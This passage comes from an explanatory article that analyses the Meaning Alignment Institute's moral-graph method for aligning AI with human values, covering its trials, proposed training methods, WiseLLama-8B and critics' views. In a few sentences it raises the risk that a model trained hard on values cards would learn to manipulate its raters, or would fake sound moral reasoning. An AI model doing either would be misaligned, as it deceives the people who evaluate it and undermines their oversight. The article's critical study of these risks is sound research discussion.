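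Participants also saw a mix of cards from their own prompt and the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own prompt. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own prompt and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But the cards may be too general to distinguish advice about an abortion from advice about homework, which would weaken the case for ranking values separately in each context. The test also favoured cards from the other prompts, because the program chose cards that resembled the participant's own value.

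### Cycles as conflicts of power

TCR deletes judgments in cycles as probable mistakes. The Meaning Alignment Institute instead expects cycles in a moral graph to come from groups that vote for whatever protects their interests rather than what they consider wise. In 2023 it proposed removing the arrows and votes involved and leaving the dispute to another method. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot resolve such cycles. They suggest training separate models for the groups or settling the matter by an ordinary vote.

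A conflict of power doesn't always produce a cycle. If a group with 60% of participants wants A to win and a group with the other 40% wants B, a simple majority draws an arrow from B to A. The stricter tests would discard that arrow, so a split vote on a single pair is a more reliable warning of such a conflict than a cycle. The process is also designed to keep these conflicts out, since the interview turns group aims into personal values and the questions about the stories cover only wisdom. If few cycles appear, the process may have resolved the conflicts or hidden them.

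### Two ways to train on a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two training methods but did not test either. In the first, a program identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the highest-ranked value for it. People or a language model then rate responses by how well they follow that value's card, and these ratings are used to train the model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The program repeats the lookup at each turn because the context can change. For instance, a user who began by asking for advice may start to panic, and a different value then applies.

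This method uses only the top of each ranking, so the spacing of the PageRank scores does not matter. But if the wrong value ranks first in a context, every rating in that context follows the wrong standard, and collecting more ratings will not average out the mistake.

In the second method, a model writes one response for each value that applies, and the program ranks the responses by their values' positions in the graph. Developers then train a reward model on the resulting pairs. For many of these pairs, the order would only be implied by other votes, because nobody voted on those two values directly. The method also assumes that a response written for a wiser value is better, but a response that expresses a wise value badly could easily be worse than one that expresses an ordinary value well.

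Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated the approach without training a model. They prompted GPT-4 to retrieve suitable cards from the graph and follow them in a conversation with a parent whose child refuses medication. Its replies were more specific than those of a model that followed general principles. The commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* credits the good replies more to the language model being anchored in ordinary human text than to the format of the values. The commenter expects that heavily training a model to score well on the cards would cause familiar problems, such as an incentive to manipulate the people who rate it.

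The same commenter warns of a feedback loop if an AI system also proposes changes to the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could propose such changes, with people checking each new arrow. The Meaning Alignment Institute sets three conditions for this: the system must not be able to fake good moral reasoning, people must be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a bizarre result. The last condition raises the problem of transitivity again, since people might approve every step and still reject the result.

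### Models trained since

After the first trial, the institute planned a larger graph with 100 prompts and participants from around the world. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. It also warned that a useful graph might have to be bigger than expected. The final report on the grant says only that other sources had funded the project.

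In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. According to its model card, it was trained first to imitate examples and then with DPO. The developers gathered and generated questions they call harmful, heavy and exploratory. They used a chain of prompts to have a language model reason about the user's situation and what to attend to in it, then write a response based on that reasoning. WiseLLama-8B also learned to tag parts of its answers with the situation and the point of attention behind them, so that readers can see which value inspired which passage.

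WiseLLama-8B therefore uses the idea behind values cards, but the training procedure described on its model card does not use participants' votes, a moral graph or PageRank. Its answers, however good, are thus not evidence about ranking values by transitive votes. Its training data are synthetic, and the developers warn that its understanding of values may not match real ethical considerations. None of the posts that the Meaning Alignment Institute published up to February 2026 has a title that mentions the release of a model trained on a moral graph.

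The institute's later work addresses broader questions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present the moral graph as an example of "thick models of value", which represent values with more structure than a preference order or plain text. They describe this family of methods as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (2026), Klingefjord praises Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models because it spells out what honesty involves, much as a values card does, but finds that it lacks a formal account of how values relate to each other and how to revise them.

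Outside opinion is brief and divided. *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a forum post, supports the graph as a tool for human groups but doubts that it will do much for AI alignment. A reader of the 2023 proposal questioned whether large public processes produce wisdom at all and would rather give the task to wise elders. The trial cannot settle that objection because it measured wisdom only by the participants' own judgments.

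Edelman and colleagues object that preference orders do not record why anyone prefers one thing to another. A moral graph records some of the reasons in its cards, contexts and stories, but PageRank uses only the arrows. Two arrows with the same number of votes therefore count equally, even if people voted for one because of a good reason and for the other because of a persuasive story.
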